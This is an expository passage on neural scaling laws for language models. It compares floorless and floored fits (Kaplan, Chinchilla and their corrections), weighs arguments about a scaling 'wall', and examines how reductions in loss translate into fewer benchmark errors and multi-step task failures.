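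*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts a data exponent from the text alone, using how quickly longer context makes the next token easier to predict and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. With no adjustable parameters, the prediction matched the learning curves of small language models. The test did not use a translation model, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

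Poor data is another possible cause. Whisper can also translate speech into English. Hours of training data explained only 24% of the variation in its BLEU scores between languages, compared with 83% of the variation in word error. Welsh had 9,000 hours of supposed translation data but scored 13 BLEU. Radford's team found that most of it was English audio with English captions, which the software had mislabelled as Welsh.

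## How fast does language-model loss fall, and what does its floor change?

The best-known exponents for language models come from fits without a floor, and they imply that a tenfold cut in loss takes 10^20 times the compute. Fits with a floor imply about 400,000 to 3 million times the compute, but only for a tenfold cut in the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Because both kinds of fit describe similar measurements, much of the dispute over whether language models face a "wall" is about whether to count all of the loss or only the reducible part.

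### Straight lines without a floor

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token). When one resource was scarce and the others were plentiful, the loss fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as the scarce resource increased.

| Resource | Exponent | Orders of magnitude covered | Multiple to halve the loss | Multiple for a tenfold cut |
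|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 6 | 9,100 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 2 | 1,500 | 3.4 × 10^10 |
| Compute, used as well as possible | 0.050 | 8 | 1.05 million | 10^20 |

Compute has the smallest exponent because it is the product of model size, batch size and training steps, which all grow as the loss falls. Kaplan's analysis recommends lowering the loss with a larger model, bigger batches and slightly more steps. Their exponents are 0.077, 0.21 and 0.76 respectively, so a tenfold cut in loss takes a model 10^13 times as large, batches 10^4.8 times as large and 10^1.3 times as many steps. Compute therefore grows by a factor of about 10^19, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.052, close to the measured 0.050.

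The straight lines for compute and data also cannot both continue indefinitely. Compute-efficient training adds data slowly, and the data line sets a minimum loss for any amount of data. At around 10^24 operations and a loss of about 1.7 per token, the compute line drops below that minimum, so at least one of the lines must bend by then. Kaplan's team called these numbers highly uncertain, but suggested that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of how unpredictable text is. A tenfold cut from a loss of 3 would bring it to 0.3, far below that estimate. The team also suggested that, as the loss levels off, its distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself.

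### Chinchilla's formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that a perfect predictor of the text would still have. The second term is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited tokens. The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times as large trained with the same compute.

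The fitted values are E = 1.69, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. The compute exponent for the reducible loss follows in four steps:

- Cutting the parameter term tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times the parameters, or about 890 times.
- Cutting the data term tenfold takes 10^(1/β) times the tokens, or about 3,200 times.
- Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so it grows by the product, about 2.9 million, or 10^6.5.
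- The compute exponent is therefore 1/(1/α + 1/β), which equals αβ/(α + β), or 0.155.

Under this formula, no other route to the same loss takes less compute than cutting both terms tenfold. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when α times the parameter term equals β times the data term, and cutting both terms tenfold preserves that balance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses the same algebra to show that the best number of tokens per parameter grows with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If the two exponents are nearly equal, this number hardly changes with scale.

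Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published fit was wrong. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 training runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five runs with very little data for their model size and fitted the same formula to the other 240, which gave a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data.

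Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting software stop too early. They also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published formula gave a recommended ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, a sign of an error because Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected formula gives about 20.

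The correction lowers the compute multiple by a factor of seven, to about 410,000. Each exponent has a standard error of 0.02. The multiple would be about 880,000 if both exponents were one standard error lower, and about 200,000 if both were one standard error higher.

| Fit | Floor | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Compute multiple above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
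| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 2.9 million |
| Refit on web text from the C4 collection | 1.87 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 470,000 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 410,000 |
| One-third exponents | fitted separately | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 1 million |

The C4 row comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which set the two exponents equal. The last row comes from *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), in which Liu and Gore argue on theoretical grounds that both exponents are always one third.

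All of these fits use Hoffmann's experiments at least in part, so they are not independent. Liu and Gore also tested their exponents on Farseer, a separately trained family of models, and found good agreement. But they fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the other constants, so the test shows that one third is compatible with the Farseer losses, not that it is the best value.

### How well the formula extrapolates

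According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code by fitting a curve with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Chinchilla's formula, which has separate terms for parameters and data, has a more mixed record. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it describes Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them, but that when it was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in compute grew.

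*Skaling* (2026) compared Chinchilla's formula with one in which model size and data interact, as they do in one of Kaplan's formulas. When the two formulas were fitted to the full set of Farseer runs, they predicted the most distant runs about equally well. When they were fitted to an L-shaped subset, Chinchilla's formula had about six times the error of the other. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) also found that Chinchilla's formula often fits worse than the alternatives, such as a small neural network trained to predict the loss. They recommend separate curves for parameters and data, each with its own floor.

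Extrapolating to a tenfold cut in reducible loss goes much further than OpenAI's extrapolation, so the multiples in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Why total loss cannot fall tenfold near its floor

A model that gives heads and tails 50% each when predicting a fair coin has a loss of 0.693 per toss. This is the floor, because no model can do better. A model that gives heads 60% has a loss of 0.714, so its reducible loss, the part above the floor, is about 0.020. If it improves its estimate to 53.2%, the reducible loss falls tenfold, to 0.002, but the total loss falls by only 2.6%.

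Large language models are in a similar position. On the corrected formula, Chinchilla has a loss of 1.974, made up as follows:

- 1.817 is the floor.
- 0.081 comes from its limited number of parameters.
- 0.075 comes from its limited training data.

A tenfold cut in total loss would bring it to 0.197, but unlimited parameters and data would lower it only 8%, to 1.817. A tenfold cut in the reducible loss would bring the total to 1.833 and take 2.4 × 10^29 operations, 410,000 times Chinchilla's compute. That is close to the largest training run that Epoch AI forecast in 2024 would be feasible by 2030. It would also need more than 50 trillion parameters and about 760 trillion tokens, 23 times as many as DeepSeek-V4 trained on.

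The measured slope of the total loss depends on how close the model is to the floor. Write the total loss as L = E + R, where the reducible loss R falls with compute at an exponent b:

- A 1% increase in compute lowers R by b%.
- R makes up only a fraction R/L of the total loss.
- The total loss therefore falls by b × R/L percent.

The local slope, which is what someone would measure by fitting a straight line over a short range of compute, is

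local slope = b × (L − E)/L

The local slope is the exponent times the reducible share of the loss. The table applies this to the corrected Chinchilla formula, assuming the best split between parameters and data. The last column shows what the multiple would be if the local slope were a permanent exponent.

| Compute (operations) | Total loss | Reducible share | Local slope | Multiple implied by the slope |
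|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 38% | 0.068 | 10^15 |
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 29% | 0.051 | 10^19 |
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 21% | 0.038 | 10^26 |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 15% | 0.027 | 10^37 |
| 10^24 | 1.96 | 7% | 0.013 | 10^77 |

Every row describes the same curve, and in every row a tenfold cut in the reducible loss takes 410,000 times the compute. The last column gives compute multiples for cuts that the formula rules out. The rows for 10^22 and 10^24 are also extrapolations, because Hoffmann's team compared model sizes at fixed compute budgets only up to 3 × 10^21.

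The reducible loss is harder to measure than the total loss because it depends on an estimate of the floor. That estimate has a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. As a model approaches the floor, this error grows relative to the reducible loss that remains.

### The case for a wall

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord argues that Kaplan's results show extremely poor returns. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. The compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the computation it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, but Ord points out that those powers are rarely above 3. In his view, better algorithms lower the prefactor but not the exponents.

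Ord also argues that, in Chinchilla's results, each further improvement takes more compute than a power law predicts, because the line on its graph showing the lowest loss for each amount of compute bends.

He sees the scaling laws as evidence of poor but predictable returns, but he does not conclude that scaling is a mistake. The economic value of a model may grow much faster than its accuracy, and in 2020 companies could still spend much more.

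Coveney and Succi compare language models with methods for scientific simulation. A grid method, which divides space into cells, has an error exponent equal to its order of accuracy divided by the number of dimensions. A second-order method therefore has an exponent of 0.1 in 20 dimensions, and a smaller one in more dimensions. Language models work in far more than 20 dimensions, so an exponent near 0.1 is impressive by this standard. But Monte Carlo simulation has an exponent of 0.5 in any number of dimensions.

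Their factor of ten billion comes from an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous because Kaplan's three exponents are all lower. They reserve the word "wall" for a negative exponent, where more resources make a model worse. They accept that language models have not hit one, but argue that progress requires too many resources to continue.

The calculation treats loss as an error that could shrink to zero, although Coveney and Succi note that pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. DeepMind's later Chinchilla work implies a different compute multiple from Kaplan's, though Coveney and Succi write that it conveys essentially the same message. Under Chinchilla's formula, no amount of compute can cut total loss tenfold, while cutting reducible loss tenfold takes a few hundred thousand to a few million times the compute, far less than 10^10 or 10^20.

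The floor also changes Ord's calculation. It produces the kind of bend he noticed in Chinchilla's curve, and subtracting it restores a power law. If accuracy is one divided by the reducible loss, compute grows as the 5.6th to 6.5th power of accuracy. That exponent is far below 20 but still about twice the exponent of 3 in his comparison.

### Did leaving out the floor make the exponents small?

Barkeshli and colleagues write that leaving the floor out of a fit can easily make an exponent less than half what it should be. The same effect appears in two losses from the corrected Chinchilla formula, 2.93 at 10^19 operations and 2.31 at 10^21. The exponent between them depends entirely on the floor one subtracts.

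| Assumed floor | Exponent | Compute multiple above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 1.0 | 0.085 | 7 × 10^11 |
| 1.5 | 0.124 | 10^8 |
| 1.69 | 0.152 | 4 million |
| 1.82 | 0.178 | 410,000 |

When the fit has no floor, the exponent is almost the same as Kaplan's. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* extracted similar exponents for total loss, 0.048 to 0.052, from earlier papers. Kaplan's small exponent can therefore be an accurate summary of the total loss, and Chinchilla's larger one of its reducible part.

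The table also shows how strongly the compute multiple depends on the floor. If the true floor were 1.5 instead of 1.82, the multiple would be nearly 300 times larger. Two measurements aren't enough to determine the floor, so researchers have to infer it from how the curve bends over a wide range.

Kaplan's measurements do not fit this explanation neatly at small scale. Kaplan's line stayed straight over eight orders of magnitude, while Chinchilla's curve gets steeper as compute decreases. Both give a loss near 3 at about 10^19 operations, but at about 10^13, Kaplan's graph shows a loss of 6 and the corrected Chinchilla formula gives 15. A model that gave every token in Kaplan's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. The teams used different text and counted parameters differently, but those differences could not explain a loss worse than uniform guessing, so Chinchilla's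 formula evidently does not apply to very small models.

Straight lines remain useful over short ranges. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which generate text by refining many tokens at once. Comparing how much compute two methods need to reach the same loss does not require knowing the floor, as long as that loss is within the measured range.

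Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found evidence of a loss floor. They measured the loss of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared it with each model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token. Loss was close to a linear function of one divided by the width. When they extended the line to infinite width, the loss stayed above zero. They attributed the remaining loss to the inherent uncertainty of language.

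They found an exponent of 0.91 for width after subtracting a constant for each model family and test set. At that rate, cutting the part of the loss that depends on model size tenfold would require a model about 13 times as wide. The number of parameters in Hoffmann's models grew as roughly the 2.5th power of width, so that means about 590 times as many parameters. Chinchilla's parameter exponents imply 750 to 890 times as many.

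Their paper suggests that making models wider is reaching its limits because it is inefficient, and recommends looking for ways to get the same performance from smaller models.

### The reply that the floor does not help

Succi and colleagues respond to Liu's paper in particular. They call the floor a "pedestal" and accept that it matters, but argue that it strengthens their case. They write the loss, relative to its value at N = 1, as

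p + (1 − p) × N^(−1/3)

Here N is the size of the dataset or model, and p is the floor's share of the loss at N = 1. They then calculate a "running exponent", which is the same thing as the local slope. When N is small, it is close to one third. The floor takes over when N passes

N_crit = ((1 − p)/p)^3

This happens at N = 729 if p is 0.1, and at about N = 970,000 if p is 0.01. Succi's team estimates that p is well above 0.01 for language models. They conclude that the exponent of one third is irrelevant at the scale of modern systems, which improve with an exponent of only 0.05 to 0.10.

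The floor makes up most of the loss. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the data term falls to the size of the floor at about 230 million training tokens, and developers now train on trillions.

Their estimate of p is less convincing, because a loss at N = 1 has no clear meaning. Extending Chinchilla's fit down to a single training token gives a loss of more than 2,000. Starting instead from a blind guess, which has a loss of 10.8, gives a p of about 0.17. Under their formula, the floor would then dominate the loss after only 120 tokens.

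A larger problem is that the exponent does not stay between 0.05 and 0.10. By their own formula, the running exponent is one sixth at N_crit, 0.10 at about 13 times N_crit and 0.05 at about 180 times N_crit, and it keeps falling towards zero after that. A single value from this curve cannot be put into 10^(1/b), which assumes the exponent is constant throughout the cut.

A shrinking slope also doesn't show that a method is inefficient, because even a perfect predictor can have a nonzero loss. For a fair coin, that loss is 0.693. Succi and colleagues point out that a sound numerical method should converge to zero error, and they treat a nonzero limit as a defect. The counterpart of numerical error in a language model is the reducible loss, the gap between the model's loss and a perfect predictor's, which does converge to zero under Chinchilla's formula.

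Their point about efficiency holds up better for the reducible loss. The exponent of one third that they attribute to Chinchilla is for data or parameters alone, but energy use depends on compute, whose exponent is about one sixth. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 to 90 times the compute, depending on the fit. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, a tenfold cut would take eight or nine years, compared with 29 years at an exponent of 0.05. Subtracting the floor therefore greatly reduces the compute needed, though the cut would still be very expensive.

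Language models compare less favorably with Monte Carlo simulation than these figures suggest, because reducible loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the predicted probability when that error is small. In the coin example, a tenfold cut in reducible loss reduced the error only from 10 percentage points to 3.2. Estimating the coin's bias from repeated tosses therefore takes 100 times as many tosses to cut the error tenfold, but only 10 times as many to cut the reducible loss tenfold.

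If a language model's errors in probability are small and shrink evenly, cutting them tenfold requires a hundredfold cut in reducible loss. This squares the compute multiple needed for a tenfold cut in reducible loss, bringing it to between 1.6 × 10^11 and 8 × 10^12. The equivalent exponent is 0.08 to 0.09, slightly below the 0.1 that Coveney and Succi chose as a generous value. Their figure of ten billion is therefore too low for this kind of accuracy, even though they ignored the floor.

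## Does a tenfold fall in loss mean a tenfold fall in wrong answers?

A tenfold fall in loss does not generally mean a tenfold fall in wrong answers. A language model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the correct output, while its task error depends only on whether its answer is correct. Either can improve while the other stays the same. Measurements of task error against compute imply exponents from about 0.13 to 0.37 on twelve common language benchmarks, so a tenfold cut in wrong answers would take from 500 to 55 million times the compute.

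### How loss and errors come apart

Suppose four versions of a model answer the same four questions. Each question has two possible answers, and the model picks the one it gives the higher probability. The table shows the probability each version gives to the correct answer.

| Version | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average loss | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
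| A | 60% | 55% | 45% | 40% | 0.71 | 2 |
| B | 70% | 65% | 55% | 51% | 0.51 | 0 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 |
| D | 99% | 99% | 99% | 45% | 0.21 | 1 |

Version B's loss is only 27% lower than A's, but A makes two mistakes and B makes none. Version C has a tenth of B's loss but can't make fewer mistakes, since B already makes none. Version D gets one question wrong, yet its loss is less than half of B's because it is nearly certain of the right answers to the other three.

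Loss and error rate do fall together if the model draws its answer at random according to its probabilities, instead of always picking the most probable one. When the correct answer has probability p, the model is wrong with probability 1 − p. Its loss is −log(p), using natural logarithms, which is close to 1 − p when p is close to one. When p is 0.95, the loss is 0.051 and the error rate is 0.05; when p is 0.99, they are 0.010 and 0.01. This holds only for the loss on the answers themselves. A language model's usual loss is an average over every token in a large collection of text, and most of those tokens have no bearing on any test question.

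Multiple-choice tests add another complication, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified as a significant reason scores are hard to predict. They studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks. To score a question, the testing software looks up the probability the model gives to each choice, rescales these probabilities to add up to one, and checks whether the correct choice has the highest. The result depends on the probabilities of particular wrong answers, which the loss does not measure. If the correct choice has a probability of 4% and a wrong one has 5%, the model gets the question wrong. If a larger model raises these to 6% and 7%, the loss on the correct choice falls from 3.2 to 2.8, but the answer is still wrong.

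### Apple's direct measurements

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted task scores directly to training compute. At Apple, they carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks. For runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, one formula described all twelve:

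−log(accuracy) = A / C^b

On some benchmarks, accuracy rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This formula can produce that S-shape, unlike an ordinary power law for accuracy.

A model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right, so the team first rescaled accuracy to make guessing count as zero:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate)

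With four choices and a guess rate of 25%, for example, a score of 70% becomes 60%.

Near full accuracy, the formula turns into an ordinary power law for errors:

- Let e be the share of wrong answers, so that accuracy is 1 − e.
- When e is small, −log(1 − e) is almost equal to e. At an error of 10% it is 0.105, and at 1% it is 0.01005.
- The formula therefore becomes e ≈ A / C^b, with b as the compute exponent.
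- Correcting for guessing divides every error by the same constant, 1 − guess rate, and so leaves b unchanged.

When accuracy is further from 100%, cutting errors tenfold takes more than 10^(1/b) times the compute. Going from 50% wrong to 5% wrong lowers −log(accuracy) by a factor of 13.5. With b = 0.2, that takes 450,000 times the compute instead of 100,000.

The table of fitted constants in the team's appendix must be mislabeled, because the column for the exponent has values from 7 to 19. The numbers make sense as the intercept and slope of a straight-line fit, with the slope in exponential form. Read that way, they give exponents from 0.13 to 0.37 and accuracies that agree with the rest of the paper. A second fit in the same appendix, with separate exponents for parameters and training tokens, supports this reading. Combining those exponents the same way as for Chinchilla's formula gives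 compute exponents within 12% of the first set.

| Benchmark | Accuracy at the largest budget, on the fitted curve | Exponent b | Exponent from the second fit | Compute multiple | Average forecast error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 62% | 0.373 | 0.363 | 480 | 5.6 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 85% | 0.287 | 0.275 | 3,000 | 3.0 |
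| SciQ (science questions) | 95% | 0.266 | 0.263 | 5,800 | 0.5 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 77% | 0.226 | 0.223 | 27,000 | 1.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 49% | 0.207 | 0.206 | 69,000 | 2.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56% | 0.186 | 0.184 | 230,000 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 79% | 0.184 | 0.189 | 270,000 | 1.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 80% | 0.182 | 0.161 | 310,000 | 2.6 |
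| HumanEval (short programs) | 42% | 0.175 | 0.167 | 510,000 | 1.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 84% | 0.154 | 0.136 | 3.1 million | 1.5 |
| LBPP (harder programs) | 13% | 0.138 | 0.132 | 17 million | 1.5 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 27% | 0.129 | 0.120 | 55 million | 1.7 |

The median error exponent is about 0.185, so a tenfold cut in error takes about 250,000 times the compute. This exponent is close to the 0.155 to 0.178 for reducible loss under Chinchilla's formula and far above Kaplan's 0.050 for total loss, so reducible loss is a reasonable guide to the typical benchmark in this set.

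A tenfold fall in loss is a poor guide to how much errors will fall on any particular benchmark. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a tenfold cut in reducible loss takes 410,000 times the compute. If Apple's curves continued that far beyond the largest run, errors on GSM8K would fall from 38% to 0.4%, about a hundredfold, while errors on WebQS would fall from 73% to 22%, about threefold.

GSM8K's steep exponent is partly due to the training data, a tenth of which came from a collection of worked mathematics. Models trained on C4 web text alone scored no better than chance on mathematics and programming, though the same formula still fitted eight of the other benchmarks well. An exponent from this table therefore depends on both the benchmark and the mix of training data, and the team warns that it may also depend on the training recipe. The team did not test models after the further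 training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

### How far the curves have been tested

Krajewski's team tested the formula by fitting it to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicting the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. A more flexible curve with a bend in it did slightly worse, at 2.5 points.

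These prediction errors are larger relative to the number of wrong answers. On HellaSwag, the average miss of 3.0 points is under 4% of the models' accuracy but about 15% of their error rate. The test also covers only a small part of a tenfold cut, because at the median exponent, 6.7 times the compute lowers −log(accuracy) by about 30%. The fitted curve reaches 90% accuracy within the measured range only on SciQ, so for the other eleven benchmarks, the region where the formula becomes an error power law is still an extrapolation.

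The team also assumed that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly, while acknowledging that mislabelled and ambiguous questions can make this impossible. In an appendix, they added a maximum accuracy to the formula and refitted it. The fitted maximum was 90.3% for PIQA, 91.2% for HellaSwag and 94.7% for LAMBADA. The average forecast error fell from 3.0 points to 0.8 on HellaSwag and from 1.5 to 0.2 on PIQA. The fitting method changed too, but improvements this large suggest that accuracy on those two benchmarks does level off below 100%. If so, no amount of compute could reduce HellaSwag errors from about 20%, the level of Apple's larger models, to 2%.

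For seven benchmarks, the fit gave no maximum accuracy below 100%. This is weak evidence that no such maximum exists, because on six of the seven the models scored below 80%, where a maximum of 97% or 98% would hardly affect the curve. The fit can also give a maximum that doesn't exist. It gave 77.6% for Winogrande and 51% for WebQS, which the team considered unlikely to be correct.

### Forecasting errors through the loss

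Most earlier forecasts of task scores first predicted a model's loss from its compute, then converted that loss into accuracy using a curve fitted to existing models. This approach is appealing because a small model's loss improves measurably even while it scores no better than chance on the benchmark.

Krajewski and colleagues trace the history of the approach. Meta used it in 2024 to forecast Llama 3's scores, first predicting the loss on the correct answers from compute, then converting that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. In the same year, a team led by Samir Gadre found that the logarithm of the average error across many tasks is roughly linear in the loss. OpenAI had used a more direct method in its 2023 report on GPT-4. It fitted a power law to the average log pass rate of smaller models on HumanEval and extrapolated over a thousandfold increase in compute. The average followed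 a smooth curve, although models sometimes got worse at individual problems as they grew.

In a two-stage forecast, the floor on the loss also sets a floor on the errors. Suppose that a model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 gets 20% of questions wrong, and that every drop of 0.1 in loss halves its errors. The loss cannot go below its floor of 1.817, so the errors cannot go below 6.7%. If every drop of 0.03 halves them instead, they can fall to 0.5%. The total loss falls by 8% in both cases, but the errors fall threefold in the first and nearly fortyfold in the second. How far the errors fall depends on the slope of the curve that converts loss to errors, which researchers can measure only for existing models.

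Close to the loss floor, the error above its own floor is nearly proportional to the reducible loss, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. A tenfold cut in reducible loss would then remove about nine-tenths of that part of the error, and the two exponents would be equal. This requires the error to depend on the total loss alone. In practice, two models with the same loss can have learned different things, for example if one was trained on mathematics and the other only on web text.

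Krajewski's team compared two-stage forecasts with their own formula, which predicts accuracy directly, on the same runs. The direct forecasts missed by an average of 1.5 percentage points across the benchmarks in this comparison, and the two two-stage versions missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-stage curves had often fitted the smaller models better than the direct ones. The team attributes the larger misses to errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the second stage converts loss to accuracy. They built both two-stage versions themselves, so a specialist in the method might have produced more accurate forecasts with it.

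These results are a partial answer to the claim that task scores are unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why a single multiple-choice answer is hard to predict from the loss. The share of correct answers over hundreds of questions can still change smoothly, just as an insurer can predict the number of claims without knowing who will make them. Krajewski's team accepts some of the criticism. Their forecasts become reliable only above a minimum amount of compute that varies by task. They also expect that tests with an all-or-nothing threshold, or a mixture of very different tasks, can still show sudden jumps or declines. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) take the sceptical view in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*.

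Xu and colleagues (2026) handle mixed benchmarks another way in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. They sort the questions into clusters, forecast the clusters that improve predictably, and use those to estimate the score on the full test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.55% across eight benchmarks. More than one method can therefore forecast the next model's score accurately, but a tenfold cut in wrong answers would take several orders of magnitude more compute than that model.

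### Two exponents for the same benchmark

In Apple's runs, a tenfold cut in GSM8K errors takes about 480 times the compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured the same benchmark with other models and got a much smaller exponent. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They tested saved versions from different points in training on 128 of the GSM8K problems, and fitted

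−log(pass rate) = E + A / C^b

The pass rate is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, and E sets a ceiling on this rate. The table shows how the fit changes with k.

| Attempts per problem | Exponent b | E | Highest possible pass rate | Compute to cut the part above E tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | about 2 | about 14% | 180 million× |
| 10,000 | 0.375 | about 0 | about 100% | 460× |

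Elsewhere, the paper summarizes the exponents as roughly 0.15 and 0.3. With those values, the two compute multiples would be about 5 million and 2,000, still a very large gap.

At best, the ceiling of 14% for a single attempt describes what these models could learn from this training data. It cannot be a property of the problems, since Apple's largest models solved about 60% of them. Even the narrower reading is uncertain, because when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, E rose to 3.87, which implies a ceiling of only 2%.

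Allowing more attempts can steepen the curve because a model then fails a problem only if every attempt fails. If each attempt at a particular problem fails independently with probability e, all k attempts fail with probability e^k. When e falls as C^(−b), e^k falls as C^(−kb), so two attempts would double the exponent. The gain is much smaller on a benchmark that mixes problems of very different difficulty, and 10,000 attempts only tripled the exponent. A pass rate over many attempts is also a poor measure of reliability unless something can pick out the successful attempt. The row for one attempt is the one that applies to a system that has to be right the first time.

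The same study gives an explicit formula for the link between loss and success. Many benchmark problems come with a worked solution, and the team measured the average probability that a model gave to these solutions. The negative logarithm of that probability is a kind of loss, and they fitted

−log(pass rate) = E + K × (solution loss)^κ

If E is zero, a tenfold fall in the solution loss divides −log(pass rate) by 10^κ. Wrong answers fall tenfold only if κ is 1 and the model is already close to full accuracy. The fitted κ rose with the number of attempts, so the conversion from loss to errors varies even within one benchmark and one family of models.

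This formula's constants stayed the same even when the team fitted it only to models that had used about 100,000 times less compute than the largest, while the compute formula's constants settled only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the largest. The two formulas were still about equally good at predicting the largest model's pass rate. The compute formula's error in −log(pass rate) for one attempt levelled off at around 10%. Forecasting a tenfold cut from an exponent of 0.121 would mean extrapolating over more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, compared with the roughly two over which the compute formula's constants were stable.

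### Training loss and test errors in small image models

Alnemari and colleagues measured the largest gap between exponents for loss and for errors, in small image classifiers. As the plain network grew, its training loss fell with an exponent of 0.84 and its test error with an exponent of 0.156. For MobileNetV2, the exponents were 0.30 and 0.106.

| Network | Parameters for a tenfold cut in training loss | Parameters for a tenfold cut in test errors |
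|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 16× | 2.6 million× |
| MobileNetV2 | 2,200× | 2.7 billion× |

Much of this gap arises because the team compared the loss on the training images with the errors on new ones. A large network can memorize its 50,000 training images, which drives the training loss towards zero without helping it much with other photographs. The largest plain network had a training loss of 0.028 but still got 24.7% of the test images wrong. The table therefore mostly measures overfitting, and training loss is a poor stand-in for errors when models see the same data many times.

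Baidu's ImageNet experiment gives a fairer comparison because it measured loss and top-1 error on the same unseen photographs. The data exponents were 0.350 for loss and 0.309 for top-1 error, a far smaller difference than that between the highest and lowest exponents in Apple's table.

Overconfidence can also raise the loss on new images without changing the number of mistakes, because each mistake adds more to the loss. A wrong answer that leaves a probability of 10% for the correct class adds 2.3 to the total loss, and one that leaves 1% adds 4.6. Alnemari's team found that the smallest plain network gave its answers an average probability of 42.5% and was right 41.7% of the time. A network with 1.2 million parameters gave its answers an average probability of 83% but was right 72% of the time.

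An error exponent also measures only the net change in errors, because larger models correct old mistakes but make some new ones. About one in eight of the largest plain network's mistakes was on an image that the smallest plain network had classified correctly. Some of this is chance, since retraining a network of the same size also changes which images it gets wrong. Still, a developer who switches to a larger model can't assume that it will be right wherever the old one was.

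### Tasks with many steps

The benchmarks so far mostly score single answers, but many practical tasks succeed only if a long series of steps all go right. If each of n steps fails with probability e, and the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. It fails with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n ≈ n × e

where the approximation holds when n × e is small.

| Steps | Task failure at 1% error per step | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
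|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

If the error per step follows A × C^(−b), where C is compute, the failure rate of an n-step task is about n × A × C^(−b) once failures are fairly rare. The number of steps multiplies the prefactor but doesn't change the exponent, so a tenfold cut in failures takes the same multiple of compute for a 100-step task as for a single step.

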